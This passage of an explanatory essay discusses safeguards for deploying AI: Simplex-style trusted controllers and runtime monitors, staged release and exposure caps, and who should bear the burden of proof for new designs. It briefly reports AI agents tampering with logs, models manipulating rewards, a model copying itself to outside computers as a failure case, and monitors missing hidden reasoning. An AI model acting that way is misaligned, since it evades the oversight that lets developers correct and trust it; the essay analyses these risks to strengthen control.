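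The designers put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. This order makes sense because a pilot can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do so. To find the right moment to intervene, the designers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that pilots wouldn't mind an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A larger margin might have led more pilots to switch the system off, leaving their aircraft unprotected, even though it would have seemed safer.

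The trusted controller can also be an older design. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex and was new at the time, but it also has a simpler secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller can handle, so Boeing gained much of the benefit of the new software and kept the protection of the older design.

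### Why the monitor needs a checkable safe region

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs *v*²/4 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second, so at 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres. If it is moving at that speed 3 metres from a shelf, it can no longer avoid a collision. The safe region therefore consists of the positions and speeds from which the robot can still stop in time. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot travels another 0.4 metres between checks, so at this speed the monitor must start braking at least 4.4 metres away.

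*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the main challenge of a Simplex design, because engineers must distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. They can do this for a robot because they know how it brakes. Like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, a monitor can enforce a limit on an agent's payments, but no simple measurement would show when medical advice is about to mislead a patient.

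The trusted controller also needs a safe action to take. A robot can usually stop, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. An AI developer would therefore have to run the monitor on a system that the agent can't reach, especially since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July 2026.

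Researchers have relaxed some of the original conditions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe, so the backup can be a neural network too. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues instead retrain the neural controller during operation and then return control to it. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

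For AI developers, the main attraction is that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the complex part changes, so the monitor can build a track record across many models. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that such a system adds cost, complexity and new openings for attackers, and isn't worth having if a simple controller could do the whole job. They also think developers still need some confidence in the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends using Simplex alongside testing and verification for physical systems that contain large AI models.

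### Staged release and exposure limits

If no monitor can recognise danger in time, a developer can still limit failures by limiting use. The newer checker in the example has a failure bound of 3 in 100,000. If the company lets it handle only 10,000 payments, the expected number of failures stays below 0.3, and the chance of any failure is at most about 26%.

The expected loss could still be as high as $3,000, while the saving on 10,000 payments is $200, so the company runs this stage mainly to gather evidence. If nothing goes wrong, the checker's record grows by a tenth, and the next stage can be a tenth larger at the same risk. At that pace, the checker needs 27 stages to reach 1.3 million payments. If the company accepts up to one expected failure per stage, each stage can be a third of the record so far, and nine stages are enough. Bishop and colleagues call their similar method for self-driving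 cars "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

The company can gather evidence more safely by running both checkers on every payment and letting only the current one decide. If the newer checker costs $0.01 per payment, another 1.2 million trials cost $12,000, which the company gets back after 600,000 payments at the lower price. But criminals won't try to fool a checker that has no effect, and the company won't notice a fraud that both checkers miss until somebody complains. So after these trials, it should still introduce the newer checker in stages.

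A cap on use limits the number of failures but not the size of each one. If a single failure lets a model copy itself to outside computers, it makes little difference whether the cap was 10,000 uses or a million. The form of access also matters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises work by Irene Solaiman, who describes a gradient from a closed model through staged release and hosted access to weights anyone can download. A developer who hosts the model can monitor its users and withdraw access, but can do neither once people have the weights. Releasing the weights should therefore come last, if at all.

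The risk of misuse also depends on who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of Claude Mythos Preview, comparing a public release with one that initially goes only to people defending computer systems. With the restricted release, attackers have to work with the previous generation of models while defenders repair weaknesses. In the paper's analysis, the benefit of this head start depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, not on its absolute capability.

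Large companies already stage their releases. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A staged release is cautious only if the developer looks for failures at each stage and is willing to stop if it finds them.

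### Where should the burden of proof lie?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The developer can either keep the older design until someone shows that the newer one is safe enough, or adopt the newer one unless someone shows that it isn't.

The best argument for the first rule is that some harm is irreversible and waiting has value. Suppose a new design would earn a company $1 million a year for ten years if safe, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $50 million in its first year. The company can adopt it now or spend a year testing it. The table shows the average result of each choice.

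| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | $4 million |
| Wait a year, with a test that always finds the flaw | $8.1 million |
| Wait a year, with a test that never finds it | $3.1 million |
| Adopt now, if the company can reverse the change and limit the damage to $5 million | $8.5 million |

In the first row, adopting now looks profitable, but waiting for a good test is worth twice as much because the company can still reject the design afterwards. Economists call this the option value of waiting. The benefit comes entirely from what the company learns, so waiting for a useless test only costs money. If the company can reverse the change cheaply, it should adopt the design at once and learn from using it.

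Anthropic's new waiting period illustrates this reasoning. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. If normal testing finds a certain kind of flaw once every 60 days on average, it has a 21% chance of finding one within 14 days and a 63% chance within 60 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by a total of 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends on a forecasting model that nobody can yet check. If it is roughly right, developers can take this precaution without slowing their work much, but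 it will add little time before superintelligence arrives.

A delay is worth more if people use it well. Anthropic says that during its six-week training delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

One argument for the second rule is that keeping the older design can also harm people. The F-16's collision avoidance system had been in service for less than two years when it saved the student pilot. If the air force had required ten years of experience first, the student would probably have died, and nobody would have blamed the rule. A newer AI filter may likewise stop attacks that the older one lets through every day. Delay can also let others build the technology first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks developers should slow down, but he rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states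 might then build powerful AI first and partly because AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty.

Supporters of caution can answer that people usually notice a new design's benefits soon after it arrives, whereas its worst failures may take years to appear. Those who favor speed can reply that this is a reason to start small, because a design can't build a track record until people use it.

The burden of proof should depend more on what happens if the decision is wrong than on which design is older. If the developer can reverse a change and has capped the damage, an estimate that the change is better on average should be enough. If a mistake would be irreversible or would mainly hurt people who had no say, whoever wants to go ahead should have to show that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI accepts a strong version of this for superintelligence. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT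 Turns 4*, the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future.

### When "well-tested" only means "familiar"

All of this assumes that the older design deserves its reputation, which is doubtful for AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the industry has only about four years' experience with assistants this widely used, and it has replaced the underlying models many times since. Boeing's 747 control laws had been in use for more than six times as long when Sha called them mature.

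The standard practices also have known faults. In reinforcement learning, models can learn to manipulate the reward instead of doing the task, and they get better at this as they become more capable, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects this to become less effective. Calling these methods "proven" would mean little more than that engineers are used to them.

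In most industries, the conservative choice is to keep building what already works. But a developer who applies last year's training method to a much more capable model is building something new, however long the method's record, because nobody has tested the two together. The engineers of Ariane 5 were in the same position when they reused software from Ariane 4.

In the invoice example, suppose the company recently replaced its agent, so only 500,000 of the current checker's 10 million payments came from the new agent. If the earlier payments don't count as evidence, the current checker's bound rises to 6 in a million, or $0.06 per payment. The newer checker then needs only about 375,000 failure-free trials with the new agent to be worth adopting, instead of 1.3 million. When the older design has a weaker record, the newer one needs less evidence to be the better choice, but this doesn't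 make either design safe.

Familiarity still has some value. Staff who have used a method for years know some of the ways it fails and where to look for trouble, whereas the faults of a new method are mostly unknown. But this knowledge helps only if they can act on it. For example, a developer gains little from knowing that a monitor misses hidden reasoning if they have no other way to catch it.

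A conservative developer should therefore stop giving older practices the benefit of the doubt and do the following instead:

- Write down the evidence for the older practice as if somebody had proposed it today, including which models it covers and which faults are known.
- Test both practices on the current model, under the same conditions and against the same attacks.
- Use both together if they fail in different ways. For example, one monitor could read the chain of thought while another examines the model's internal activity.
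- Rely more on limits that work the same way whichever practice wins, such as access permissions, spending caps and delays before large actions. Many of these have a long record in ordinary computing.

If neither practice is good enough for the harm at stake, the developer should choose neither. It can keep the existing model in its existing uses, where its record applies, and hold back the more capable one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has done something similar by postponing the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse.

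The same test should apply before training, because a model can do harm even if it is never released. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. That promise would be easier to judge if the company said in advance what evidence would convince it.
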